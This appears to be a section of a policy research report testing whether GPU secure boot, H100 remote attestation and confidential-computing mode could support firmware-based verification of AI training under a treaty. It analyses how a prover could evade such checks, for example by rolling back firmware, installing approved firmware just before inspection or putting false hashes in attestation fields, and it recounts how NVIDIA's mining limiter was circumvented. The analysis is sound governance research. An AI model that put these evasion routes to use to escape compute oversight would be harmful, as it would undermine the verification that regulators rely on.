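Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University have checked part of this account from outside. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked on a server with eight H100s. They modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver to record its exchanges with the GPU, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents, talks and forum posts. An NVIDIA engineer had given the order on the company's forum: first the external root of trust, then three control processors inside the GPU, called the FSP, the GSP and SEC2. Combined with what Gu and colleagues saw in the driver, the sequence is as follows:

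1. On boards that have one, the external root of trust checks the firmware of the FSP (Foundation Security Processor). It is a microcontroller made by another company, Microchip. The FSP's own read-only start-up code checks the same firmware, so an attacker would have to get past both.
2. The driver, which runs on the host CPU, places two pieces of firmware for the GSP (GPU System Processor) in ordinary system memory. One is a small loader and the other is the resource manager, the main control program. The driver then sends the FSP the loader's address along with its hash, public keys and signatures.
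3. The FSP copies the loader and checks NVIDIA's signature on it. Only then can the loader run.
4. The loader copies the resource manager into the GPU's memory, checks that it is authentic and unaltered, and starts it on the GSP.
5. The GSP starts SEC2, a processor that NVIDIA designed for confidential computing. This step rests on the forum post, because it happens inside the GPU, where Gu and colleagues couldn't observe it.

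In step 2 the firmware passes through memory that the machine's owner controls. The FSP makes its own copy before checking the signature, so the check detects any earlier change and the owner can't swap the firmware afterward.

NVIDIA ships the GSP's firmware with each driver release, so it can change the firmware without changing the hardware. An ordinary driver update could therefore retrofit existing chips with logging firmware. However, an owner who installs an older driver also gets its older firmware. The checks in steps 3 and 4 only establish that the code is authentic, so preventing such rollbacks would also require enforcing a minimum version.

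Gu and colleagues also observed the GSP doing something close to what a weight snapshot requires. In confidential-computing mode, the driver can have the GSP read part of the GPU's memory, encrypt it and copy it to the host. They counted 453 of these reads over the life of one virtual machine. The transfers they timed were at most 4,096 bytes, while each of their GPUs had 80 GB of memory, and separate copy engines handle most of the traffic. Still, NVIDIA's firmware can already read the memory and send out a copy, which is one of the abilities Shavit assumed. His firmware would also have to interrupt a training run at a random moment and use the GPU's main processor to hash a shard, which is harder than answering a request from the driver.

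Much about the three processors remains unclear. In a conference talk, NVIDIA engineers said that the FSP sets up confidential computing and produces attestation reports, but the company's patents assign those tasks to SEC2. Gu and colleagues thought the discrepancy made no difference to security, because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. It would matter to anyone deciding where to add a logging function. The design also changes between generations. The driver's code suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, onward, so a verifier who had studied the H100 would have to study its successor separately.

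### AMD and Google

There is much less evidence about other makers' chips from 2022 and 2023. Shavit wrote that Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD had agreed to integrate Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design published in 2022 by the Open Compute Project, an industry group. The agreement was a plan for later chips, so it doesn't show what AMD's MI250 or Google's TPUs of the time could do.

There is also CNAS's example of Google's remote checks on the chips in its data centers. Google could hardly run these checks without a root of trust somewhere in its servers, but it could be in a chip other than the TPUs. The claim that AI chips already contained these features is therefore well supported only for NVIDIA.

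### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Shavit cited NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining as a precedent. The limit applied to GeForce gaming cards, which this report does not count as AI chips, but it is still a useful test because NVIDIA was trying to restrict one kind of computing on hardware that others owned.

In 2021, people could earn money by mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which meant using graphics cards to search for hashes that met the network's conditions. Miners were buying cards that were already scarce. On 18 February, NVIDIA announced its response in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021). The driver for the new RTX 3060 would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the card's mining speed by about half. NVIDIA would also sell miners a separate line of cards without display outputs.

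The limiter also looked for signs of a mining machine, such as a card with no monitor attached (Smith 2021, *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*). To prevent its removal, NVIDIA relied on more than the driver. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* quoted NVIDIA's Brian Del Rizzo, who had described a "secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS (firmware)".

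The limit lasted about a year and a half, and NVIDIA itself caused the first failure:

- **March 2021.** NVIDIA released a driver for developers that let the RTX 3060 mine at full speed in some configurations. The company admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. Users didn't need to modify the driver or the firmware, as XDA Developers noted in *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*.
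- **May 2021.** New RTX 3060 cards began to require a later driver, so they couldn't use the faulty one. Smith's guess was that NVIDIA had blown a fuse on the new chips so that they would reject older firmware. Later that month NVIDIA extended the limit to three more models. Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, made clear that this covered only newly manufactured cards and not those that customers already had.
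- **August 2021.** NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, released a version that restored about 70% of full speed on the limited cards.
- **May 2022.** NiceHash announced that it could restore full speed on nearly all of them, as The Block reported in *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). The website Benchmark.pl confirmed the result independently, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Two models with a newer version of the limiter held out for a time, until NiceHash reached 90% on those too, as Tom's Hardware reported in *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.
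- **October 2022.** Users found that NVIDIA's latest driver no longer applied the limit, as described in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). By then it had no purpose, because Ethereum had stopped using mining on 15 September. PC Gamer, in *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, described the limiter as having become mostly, if not entirely, possible to circumvent.

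In April 2021 Smith thought the limiter had largely held up apart from NVIDIA's own mistake, and owners of most limited cards had to wait until spring 2022 for full speed. If the aim was to make gaming cards less attractive to miners for a few months, it may have worked. A treaty would need a restriction that held for much longer against governments with far more money and expertise than a mining company.

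The March failure shows the problem with old versions. Every RTX 3060 already sold could keep using the faulty driver, and NVIDIA responded by changing the cards it hadn't yet made. If a chipmaker mistakenly released a firmware version that lacked logging, a prover could use that version for as long as its chips accepted it.

Recognizing the forbidden work was probably the harder problem in the long run. NiceHash provided its unlocks through its mining software, and whoever writes a program can change the features a limiter uses to recognize it. Ethereum mining was also easy to recognize because every miner had to run the same published algorithm. Training has no such fixed form, and Shavit acknowledged that firmware has no simple way to tell it from climate modeling. The precedent therefore counts heavily against firmware meant to block certain kinds of training.

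The failure of NVIDIA's mining limiter counts less against his own design, in which the firmware copies the weights at random moments and people work out later what the copies mean. The firmware therefore doesn't have to recognize training on the monitored chips. Evasion is also riskier under his design. Miners could try one trick after another without penalty and see from the card's speed which one worked. A prover might notice whether its chips were still taking snapshots, but it couldn't be sure that a false record would get past the inspectors, and being caught would have consequences.

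### What the first premise gets right

An H100 has an on-chip root of trust and, unless somebody defeats the protections, runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. That part of the first premise was true by 2023, and parts of it were true of NVIDIA's older data-center GPUs. But NVIDIA's firmware had no logging function for secure boot to protect. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which came out of an August 2024 workshop, still discussed open research questions and what hardware "could support", including verifiable reports of how much compute a job had used.

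If NVIDIA wrote and signed logging firmware, secure boot would keep a prover from replacing it with its own version. Secure boot would not ensure that the logging worked as promised, because a signature only identifies who approved the code. For example, the driver that lifted the mining limit in March 2021 was genuine NVIDIA software.

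## What a remote attestation report proves

Secure boot produces no evidence that an inspector in another country could examine, so the inspector has to rely on remote attestation. The second premise, that existing features show which code a chip is running, depends on how much an attestation report can prove.

### The parties to an attestation

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out a common vocabulary for checks of this kind. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2023. It divides the work into roles:

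| Role | Job | In a check on an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The H100 |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce reliable evidence | NVIDIA, through certificates |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | NVIDIA |
| Attestation checker | Compares the evidence with the expected measurements under a policy | A program on the user's machine, or a service that NVIDIA runs |
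| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | Normally the chip's user; under a treaty, the verifier |

Birkholz and colleagues use "verifier" for the role that does the checking, while Shavit used it for a government or inspectorate. A government checking compliance with a treaty is closer to what Birkholz and colleagues call the "relying party".

Evidence consists of claims about the attester, such as the hash of its firmware. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organization. A reference value is the measurement the checker expects if the device has loaded the right code.

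An attestation report proves little if the code being examined also writes the report, because a dishonest program could report the hash of an honest one. Attesters therefore work in layers, as in measured boot, with each layer measuring the next. Birkholz and colleagues note that the operating system's kernel could then measure an application. In principle, this chain of measurements could extend to a training program, but someone has to build each step.

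Remote attestation can follow two models. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a checker, receives a signed result and presents it to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the attester gives the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a checker. The background-check model suits a treaty better because the verifier, as the relying party, can choose the checker instead of accepting a result that the prover obtained.

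Remote attestation became common through the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, developed the TPM's specifications in the early 2000s. A TPM keeps a running record of the loaded software and signs it on request. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, it doesn't measure anything itself, so other components have to supply the measurements. Its reports are only as reliable as the first component that supplies measurements.

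### An H100 attestation step by step

The H100 has the equivalent of a TPM's functions inside the chip. Combining NVIDIA's description with what Gu and colleagues observed gives the following sequence:

1. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a private key into the chip's fuses. This device identity key is different for every chip. According to Nertney, NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and destroys all copies of the private one. It also issues a certificate for the key.
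2. Each time the chip fully resets, it combines its fused secret with the measurements of certain firmware to derive another key pair, the attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for it.
3. The checker collects the chip's certificates. Gu and colleagues found a chain of five. The attestation certificate and the device identity certificate come from the GPU. NVIDIA's provisioner, model and root certificates come from the driver. Each one vouches for the one below it, and the root certificate vouches for itself.
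4. The checker replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then checks every signature in the chain and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The checker sends the chip a nonce, a random number of at least 128 bits that nobody should use twice.
6. The chip returns a report signed with the attestation key. The report contains the nonce, 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component, and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions.
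7. The checker verifies the signature, using the public key in the attestation certificate, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
8. The checker uses the version identifiers to fetch NVIDIA's reference values. One file covers the driver release and another covers the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card itself. Both files have their own signatures and certificate chains, which the checker also verifies.
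9. The checker compares the records with the permitted values. If there is a mismatch, it concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work.

Steps 4 and 8 rely on servers that NVIDIA runs, which a government may not want to depend on. Nertney mentions that sites with no outside connection can check reports locally, but warns that their revocation data may be out of date.

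The nonce stops a prover from answering with an old report. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, too many for a collection of reports signed in advance to have a realistic chance of including the right one. This works only if the verifier chooses the nonce. In the procedure Nertney describes, NVIDIA's software kit generates it on the user's side, so a prover who had tampered with that software could get a chip to sign a report in March and submit it in June. NVIDIA's checking service stores the nonces it has processed for each chip for 24 hours and rejects repeats, but this nonce would not be a repeat.

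Deriving the attestation key from the firmware limits the damage from a flaw in one version. For example, an attacker might exploit a bug in version 4 to extract its attestation key. Version 5 has different measurements and therefore a different key, if the key derivation includes the changed code, so the attacker couldn't use the stolen key to impersonate version 5. But an attacker who physically extracted the fused secret could derive all the keys.

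Whether a device passes also depends on the checker's policy. Nertney describes a policy step for when some measurements don't match but the owner knows why and accepts the device anyway. This is sensible for a company checking its own machines, but under a treaty the verifier would have to write the policy. The verifier would also need a list of acceptable versions, because NVIDIA publishes reference values for its ordinary releases. If NVIDIA added logging in a later release, a chip running an earlier one could still match NVIDIA's reference values.

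### What the report covers and leaves out

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) examined these reports on H100s in Google's cloud. CENSUS is a security company based in Athens. Together with Gu and colleagues' description, its findings show which of a verifier's questions a GPU's report can answer:

| Question | Answer in the GPU's report |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine NVIDIA chip, and which one? | Yes, through the device identity certificate |
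| Which firmware is it running? | Yes, as hashes of the VBIOS and of the firmware that the driver loads |
| How is it configured? | Partly, through hashes of the fuses and selected settings |
| Which driver is in use? | A version identifier, but no proof that the driver is unaltered |
| Which program is the GPU executing? | No |
| What data is it processing? | No |
| How many hours has it worked, or how many operations has it done? | No |
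| Which other chips is it working with? | No |
| Where is it, and who owns it? | No |

The attestation report contains hashes of the GPU firmware that comes with the driver, but CENSUS found that it provides no guarantee about the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the set-up of the encrypted connection to the GPU even if the GPU's firmware matched every reference value.

The report doesn't cover a user's programs and data because comparing hashes only works for things that should be identical on many machines, such as a firmware release. Weights change at every training step, and every developer's data is different, so nobody could publish a reference value for a chip's memory in the middle of a run.

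NVIDIA's attestation report leaves out which program and data the user sends to the GPU, because its customers already know this. Someone who rents a GPU to process medical records needs to know that the GPU is genuine and that its firmware will protect the records from the company that owns the server. Under a treaty, the relying party is an outsider checking on the user, so it most wants to know which program and data the user ran.

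A verifier can get some of the facts missing from the report elsewhere. Shavit's directory of chip owners would link a chip's serial number to an owner, and the identity certificate could confirm that a response came from that chip. But the chip can respond over a network from anywhere, so if the prover secretly sold it, the buyer could still use it to answer on the prover's behalf. Partly for this reason, inspectors physically examine the chip in Shavit's design.

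Rules on training runs also require evidence about groups of chips. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes a separate procedure for the switches that connect GPUs in a server. Birkholz and colleagues describe a composite device, in which one component gathers evidence from the others and adds evidence about the layout of the whole. A server with eight GPUs could work this way. A run on 49,000 chips would need evidence gathered in the same way across thousands of servers, along with some evidence that they had all worked on the same model.

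### The host processor's own report

The GPU's report is only half of the evidence in a confidential-computing system. The user's software runs on the host CPU in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer that the CPU's TEE isolates from the server's operator. The GPU starts outside this protected area, so Red Hat (2026) lists attesting it before use as one condition for bringing it in. Because the CPU and GPU have independent TEEs, customers had to get evidence from two services. Intel describes a joint service with NVIDIA that checks both, but CENSUS couldn't get the joint check to work on Google's cloud in April 2025 and linked the two reports by hand.

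The report from an Intel CPU contains four kinds of information that matter here:

- a measurement of the Intel software that isolates virtual machines from one another
- a measurement of the virtual machine's initial memory, which contains its start-up firmware
- four registers that record what the machine loads during start-up and afterward, much as a TPM does
- a field of 64 bytes that software inside the machine can fill with anything

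The registers can extend the evidence to the operating system, the GPU driver and the training program. CENSUS mentions two Linux tools for this. IMA can record hashes of files as the system uses them, and dm-verity checks a disk against a known hash. The prover has to configure the virtual machine to use such tools, and the verifier has to know which values to expect.

CENSUS tested whether an outsider could predict some of these values. It built a virtual machine from a public version of the Ubuntu operating system, calculated the expected measurements and compared them with those in the CPU's report. One register matched and two stayed at zero, as expected for that start-up method. CENSUS didn't calculate the remaining one, which varies more with events during start-up. It could reproduce the measurement of the start-up firmware with a Google tool, but Google hadn't published the firmware's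 source code. It also couldn't rebuild Intel's isolation software, so it had to treat that hash as a black box.

A hash identifies code only for someone who already knows which code produces it. For the Intel program that signs the CPU's reports, CENSUS compiled the published source and got the same hash as Intel's version. A verifier could then read the source to learn what the program does. For the isolation software, the verifier could only confirm that a server was running the same unknown program as before.

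The 64-byte field is the most flexible part of the CPU's report. It has room for two 256-bit hashes, or for a 256-bit nonce and one hash. CENSUS used it to connect the CPU's report with the GPU's, as follows:

1. The client sends a nonce to a server program in the virtual machine. The program creates a new key and certificate, and puts the nonce and a hash of the certificate in the field.
2. The client checks the CPU's report, then opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the other end is using the same certificate.
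3. Over this connection, the client asks for the GPU's attestation. The server program chooses another nonce, gets the GPU's report checked by NVIDIA's service and passes on the result.
4. If the result is acceptable, the client uploads its work over the same connection.

This prevents a dishonest server from answering with an honest server's report. But the server program chooses the GPU's nonce, so the client has to trust that program based on the measurements in the CPU's report. A verifier could avoid this dependence by supplying both nonces.

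A training program could use the field in the same way to report a hash of its data and settings, which is one route to attested training software. The CPU signs whatever the software puts there without checking whether it is true, so a program that trained on one dataset and entered the hash of another would still produce a valid report. The verifier would therefore also need the program's measurement, and would have to understand the program well enough to know that it enters the right hash.

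### Two owners with matching reports

Suppose two companies each have a server full of H100s with the same driver and VBIOS. One is training a model to predict the shapes of proteins, which the rules allow, and the other is training a model to write cyberweapons, which the rules forbid. The verifier sends each company a nonce and gets back a report. The chip identities, nonces and signatures differ, but the firmware measurements and version identifiers are the same. Both reports pass, and the verifier can't tell from them which run is forbidden.

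Shavit wrote that useful and criminal models require the same chips, and that training them differs at most in the code and data. A GPU's attestation report does not cover the training code or data.

The CPU's report would help if the companies used different training programs and both programs were measured, because the verifier might recognize one as designed for proteins. But training programs are often general-purpose. If both companies used the same public library to train a standard type of network, the reports could match again, and the runs would differ only in their data files and a few settings. If the program reported hashes of those, the verifier could see that the hashes differed but not which one came from the forbidden dataset. The hashes would become useful later, when the prover had to reveal the matching files to a trusted cluster.

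Shavit's proposal doesn't need the two companies' reports to differ. If both reports showed that the chips were running firmware that takes weight snapshots, each company would have to explain its snapshots with training transcripts, and inspectors would find the difference in the transcripts.

### Approved firmware shortly before an inspection

A report with a fresh nonce shows what the chip had loaded when it answered, but gives little evidence of what it had loaded the week before. Shavit anticipated that a prover might "delay updating the chip's firmware until shortly before inspection". For instance, a rule might take effect on January 1, with the first inspection on July 1. The prover could train a forbidden model on old firmware for six months and install the logging firmware on June 30, and every certificate, signature and measurement would be correct at the inspection the next day.

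The log might expose a cheating prover. At Shavit's average rate of one snapshot every ten days, a chip that had run the logging firmware for 180 days should have about 18 snapshots. If the timing is random, the probability of having none is e^(−18), or less than one in ten million. The prover could still claim that the chip had been switched off or was exempt from logging, so an empty log would justify further questions but wouldn't prove a violation.

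Shavit's remedy, early attestation, is much stronger when combined with rollback protection. Once the chip's minimum firmware version has risen, a single report shows that the chip can't return to firmware that lacks logging. The H100's report includes a hash of the fuses, where a chip could store this minimum. In principle, a report could therefore show that the chip can no longer return to that older firmware, if NVIDIA used the fuses this way and published the right reference value.

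Unless a permanent change to the chip prevents it, the chip could load the approved firmware for the report and then restart with an older version. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that evidence can include claims about when a device's state changed. Newer TPMs similarly include a count of restarts in their signed reports, so a checker can tell whether the computer restarted between two reports. Gu and colleagues describe no such counter in the H100's report.

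The verifier could also send challenges at random times. In the earlier example, a forbidden run occupied about 49,000 chips. If the verifier challenged each chip once every ten days on average, one of the run's chips would receive a challenge about every 18 seconds. A prover using old firmware would have to restart each challenged chip with the approved version before answering, which would clear the chip's memory and hold up the rest of the run.

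Whether this worked would depend on the deadline. With an hour to respond, the prover could pause the run once an hour, restart the 200 or so chips that had received challenges and answer for all of them, which would make the run a little longer. With only a few seconds, there would probably be no time to save the weights, restart the chip and answer. But short deadlines might produce false alarms whenever a network failed. They also require a constant connection to the verifier, and Shavit expected that some secure data centers would have no connection to the outside world.

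### Attesting behavior instead of a hash

In the mid-2000s, researchers working on trusted computing proposed property-based attestation, in which a device would attest that its software has a certain property instead of reporting the software's hash. They objected that every update produces a new hash, so checkers need long lists of approved versions. They also objected that a hash reveals exactly which product somebody is using, which a relying party could use to exclude a competitor's software. Property-based attestation is attractive for AI governance because a verifier wants to know about properties, such as whether a run stayed below 10^26 FLOP or whether a chip records its weights at random moments.

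A device's signed statement that it behaves well needs evidence to support it. One method is for a trusted organization to examine the program and issue a certificate linking its hash to the claimed property. The device then shows that it is running a program certified for that property, ideally without revealing which program. This still relies on a hash, and the relying party must also trust the organization's judgment. If somebody finds a flaw in the program, the organization has to withdraw the certificate, even though the hash hasn't changed.

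Another method is to measure the program's behavior while it runs. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this, since they define evidence to include telemetry and inferences as well as measurements of code. For example, firmware could count a chip's operations and include the total in a signed report. The verifier would still have to establish that the counting firmware was correct, then add up the totals from all the chips that worked on the same run.

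Rice's theorem, a result from computability theory, implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. People can still prove properties of particular programs, especially ones with a simple, fixed structure. Restricting developers to such programs would make verification easier but limit what they could try in research.

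Certifying a training program's code also doesn't show whether a run was permitted, because the same code can produce a protein model or a cyberweapon model depending on its inputs. "Doesn't train dangerous models" is too vague a property to prove. Shavit's design needs only a much narrower property, that the firmware takes snapshots at random times and hashes them correctly. Experts could check a few thousand lines of firmware for that more easily than they could check every developer's training code.

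### How much of the second premise holds

A fresh report from an H100 in confidential-computing mode shows which firmware the chip is running, provided the chip's keys are still secret. In this narrow sense, NVIDIA supplied the firmware attestation that Shavit assumed. NVIDIA's *Attestation* lists a confidential virtual machine and an H100 or later GPU that supports confidential computing as requirements, which excludes the V100s and Ampere chips already in data centers. Red Hat lists two later generations that qualify, Blackwell and Rubin, so the share of chips that can attest should grow as owners replace older ones.

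For chips without attestation, Shavit proposes logging from the attached host CPU as a fallback. This would give a verifier good evidence about the logging program on the CPU but much weaker evidence about the GPU, because the CPU's report can't establish that the GPU is running genuine firmware or sending the logging program its real weights.

Attestation is weakest for the developer's training program, the code that the rules mostly concern. A verifier can learn which training program is in use only if the prover runs it in a confidential virtual machine that records a hash of it, and the verifier knows which program that hash belongs to.

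## Confidential-computing modes in the 2022–2023 data-center GPUs

NVIDIA ties attestation to a larger feature, the H100's confidential-computing mode, which lets a company run programs on a rented GPU without showing its code or data to whoever operates the server. The first premise was that AI chips customers have already bought include the needed features. Whether that holds for this mode depends on when customers could use it and for what kind of work.

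### What the mode protects, and from whom

Companies routinely encrypt data when they store it or send it over a network, but a processor has to work on the decrypted version. On a rented server, the cloud company controls the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines. A dishonest administrator could use it to copy a customer's records or model weights from memory.

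Nertney gives three goals for the H100's mode. The operator should be unable to read the customer's code and data, change them, or capture them by attaching a recording device to the wires between CPU and GPU. Gu and colleagues describe the attacker in more detail, as someone who controls the server's operating system and hypervisor, can install other firmware on the GPU, and can unplug it. NVIDIA doesn't claim to stop sophisticated physical attacks or an operator who cuts the power.

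These roles don't match those in AI governance, where the suspect is the prover. The prover may well train in its own data center, which makes it both customer and operator. The mode then protects the prover's work from everyone else, including an inspector who plugs a device into the server.

The roles fit better in the trusted cluster that Shavit proposed for rechecking parts of a training run. If the verifier operated that cluster, the prover would be in the position of a cloud customer, and the mode could help reassure it that nobody was copying its weights. But a government with the machines in its own building could attempt the physical attacks that NVIDIA excluded from its threat model.

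### How the parts work together

This protection also requires a CPU that can run confidential virtual machines, using AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The CPU encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate temporary key, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted data. The GPU's driver runs inside the virtual machine, where the operator can't tamper with it.

The CPU also keeps other devices out of this private memory, and that includes the GPU. Data therefore has to pass through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach and the operator can read. A batch of training data takes the following route:

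1. When the driver starts, it and the GPU agree on a shared secret, using a method that works even if others are listening. Gu and colleagues found that the two sides derive 44 separate keys from it, for different channels and directions.
2. The virtual machine encrypts the batch, adds a tag computed with the key, and puts both in the bounce buffer.
3. The GPU copies the batch, checks the tag and decrypts the data into a protected region of its own memory.
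4. The GPU computes on the decrypted data at its normal speed.
5. The GPU encrypts the results and sends them back through the buffer.

The tag lets the receiver detect any change to a message. Both ends also count messages and use the count in the encryption, so the receiver will reject a valid message that the operator records and sends again.

The protected region takes up most of the GPU's memory. The GPU's copying circuits encrypt any data they move out of the region. Once a program on the GPU has used the region, the hardware blocks that program from any memory outside it, so the program can't write data where the operator can read it.

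The last part is a firewall on the PCIe connection between the CPU and the GPU. Server software normally controls a GPU by reading and writing its registers, which hold settings and status, and it can also read the GPU's memory directly. The firewall blocks access to the memory and to all but a few registers, which the operator needs for basic management. According to Nertney, the mode also disables the GPU's debugging port and limits the server's remote-maintenance controller to information about the card's general health.

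NVIDIA offers three settings:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Off | Standard operation, with no encryption and no firewall |
| On | Every protection is active, and the GPU's performance counters are disabled |
| Developer tools | The same encryption, but the paths that programmers need for measuring performance stay open |

Changing the setting requires resetting the GPU. During the reset, the firmware locks the memory and wipes it before anyone can use the chip again.

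### What leaked on an H100

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte window through which a server reaches an H100's registers, four bytes at a time, or about 4.2 million reads in each setting. The share of fields returning a non-zero value fell from 7.94% with the mode off to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, with it on, and nearly all the rest returned zero. NVIDIA hasn't published what the registers do, so nobody outside the company can tell whether those 1,042 are harmless. The researchers asked NVIDIA to explain them.

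They also examined the traffic through shared memory. They found six kinds, and the protection varied:

| Traffic between CPU and GPU | What the operator could still learn or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP, the GPU's main control processor | Could read the headers and queue positions, and by changing the positions might repeat, reorder or skip commands |
| Memory copies made by the GSP | Could estimate the size of a copy from the time it took |
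| Reports of memory errors | Could see when the GPU logged a new error |
| Management of memory shared between CPU and GPU | Could see and alter some queue positions, though signatures on the commands limit the damage |
| Wiping of memory after use | Could read the wiping commands and alter the signals that report completion |
| The user's own programs and data | Unknown, because the NVIDIA software that handles them is closed |

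The first leak was easy to exploit. The driver and the GSP share a table of memory addresses, and its first entry is the table's own address. An attacker can therefore search memory one page at a time for an address stored at its own location, then use the table to find every command in the queue. The commands are encrypted, but their headers are not, and a header can reveal which type of command is waiting.

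Gu and colleagues reported no leak of weights or training data, but the one path they couldn't inspect carries most of both. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

The weakness in the command queue would matter for a logging function. If a driver command triggered each weight snapshot, a prover who operated the server might be able to make the GPU skip one. In Shavit's design, firmware inside the chip determines when to take a snapshot, so there is no driver command to intercept.

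### What customers could use, and when

The hardware arrived about two years before the finished software:

- **2022.** NVIDIA released the Hopper generation. Ubuntu's *Run Confidential AI Workloads on NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU* describes confidential computing as one of its major new features and the H100 as its first GPU.
- **July 2023.** NVIDIA opened the software to selected users as a private preview, according to NVIDIA's *H100*, a list of the company's posts about the chip. Nertney's white paper has the date 25 July. Besides warning that the early releases might fall short of the paper's claims, he advised customers against using them with real data or code.
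- **February 2024.** NVIDIA (2024) formally released the feature, for a virtual machine with direct control of an H100. The company announced the release on its blog on 25 April. Microsoft's Azure was the first cloud service to offer it, as Su, in *Now in General Availability*, wrote for NVIDIA.
- **April 2025.** NVIDIA released a version for servers with eight H100s or H200s, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute*, another list of its posts.

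All five governance proposals came out before February 2024. When Shavit published his paper in March 2023, NVIDIA hadn't yet started even its preview of confidential computing. His proposal didn't need the encryption, but it did need chips to attest to their firmware, and NVIDIA offers GPU attestation only with a confidential virtual machine. When CNAS and RAND published their reports in January 2024, confidential computing was still in preview, and NVIDIA considered the preview unfit for sensitive work.

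The A100, NVIDIA's data-center GPU from the Ampere generation that preceded Hopper, doesn't support confidential-computing mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the older chips that lack the mode. An A100's owner therefore can't add the mode through a software update.

SEV-SNP is a confidential-computing feature of AMD's server CPUs. It allows an AMD CPU to host an H100 in confidential mode, but it is not evidence that AMD's own accelerators, such as the MI250, have such a mode. Chrapek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that NVIDIA had the only accelerator-based protected environment coming into large-scale use. The AMD products that CNAS cited as evidence therefore support the premise at most for the host processor.

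### Training on more than one H100

The 2024 release let a confidential virtual machine use only one GPU, so Gu and colleagues had to test the eight H100s in their server one at a time. One GPU is enough to run or fine-tune a small model, but the runs that a treaty would cover need thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

The 2025 release for eight-GPU servers, which NVIDIA calls Protected PCIe, removed part of the limit. One virtual machine can now control all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them, and NVIDIA extended attestation to the switches. But Protected PCIe encrypts only the traffic between CPU and GPU. Data travels unencrypted over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, because encryption would have slowed it down. Nertney's white paper had described encrypted transfers over NVLink, so his warning about the early releases was justified.

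Without encryption on NVLink, a GPU also has no authentication tag to check who sent the data it receives. If two attested GPUs shared a key, the tag on each message would be evidence that the message came from the other chip. A verifier could use that evidence to help determine which chips worked together on a run.

The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory either. Nertney says NVIDIA considers this memory, which sits in the same package as the processor, safe from common tools for tapping wires.

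The connection between servers is a bigger obstacle. Normally a GPU can send data to a GPU in another server without going through the CPU. Confidential virtual machines with H100s couldn't do this, and Chrapek and colleagues report that this limited transfers to 3 gigabytes a second, compared with 40 without the mode. The example run of 49,000 chips would occupy more than 6,000 servers with eight GPUs each. Training a large model in this mode was hardly practical with such slow connections between servers.

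### How much the H100's mode slows work down

In confidential-computing mode, the GPU does arithmetic at full speed because it works on decrypted data. Moving data or commands across an encrypted boundary takes extra time, so the slowdown depends on how often a program does this.

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on one H100 rented from Azure. In confidential mode it produced 4% to 8% less text per second, and the slowdown shrank as they gave the model more work at a time. This workload is close to the best case for confidential mode, because the weights stay on the GPU and only short texts go in and out.

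However, the mode can slow a server considerably if the server has to keep loading different models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) had one H100 switch among Llama-3.1-8B, gemma-7b and granite-7b as requests came in. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher with the mode off, so turning it on cut throughput by about 31% to 41%. The researchers attributed the slowdown mainly to encrypting and decrypting the weights each time a model was loaded. Nertney puts the speed of encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU at about 4 gigabytes a second, so filling an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory takes at least 20 seconds.

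Weight snapshots would go through the same channel in the other direction. At Shavit's average rate, some chip in the 49,000-chip run would take a snapshot about every 18 seconds, and copying a chip's full memory would take longer than that. Weights fill only part of the memory, but the run would still lose a great deal of time if all the chips had to wait for each copy to finish. The firmware could avoid this by quickly copying the weights to a spare area on the GPU, then letting the chip continue while it sends the copy out. The prover would have to leave some of its most expensive memory empty for this.

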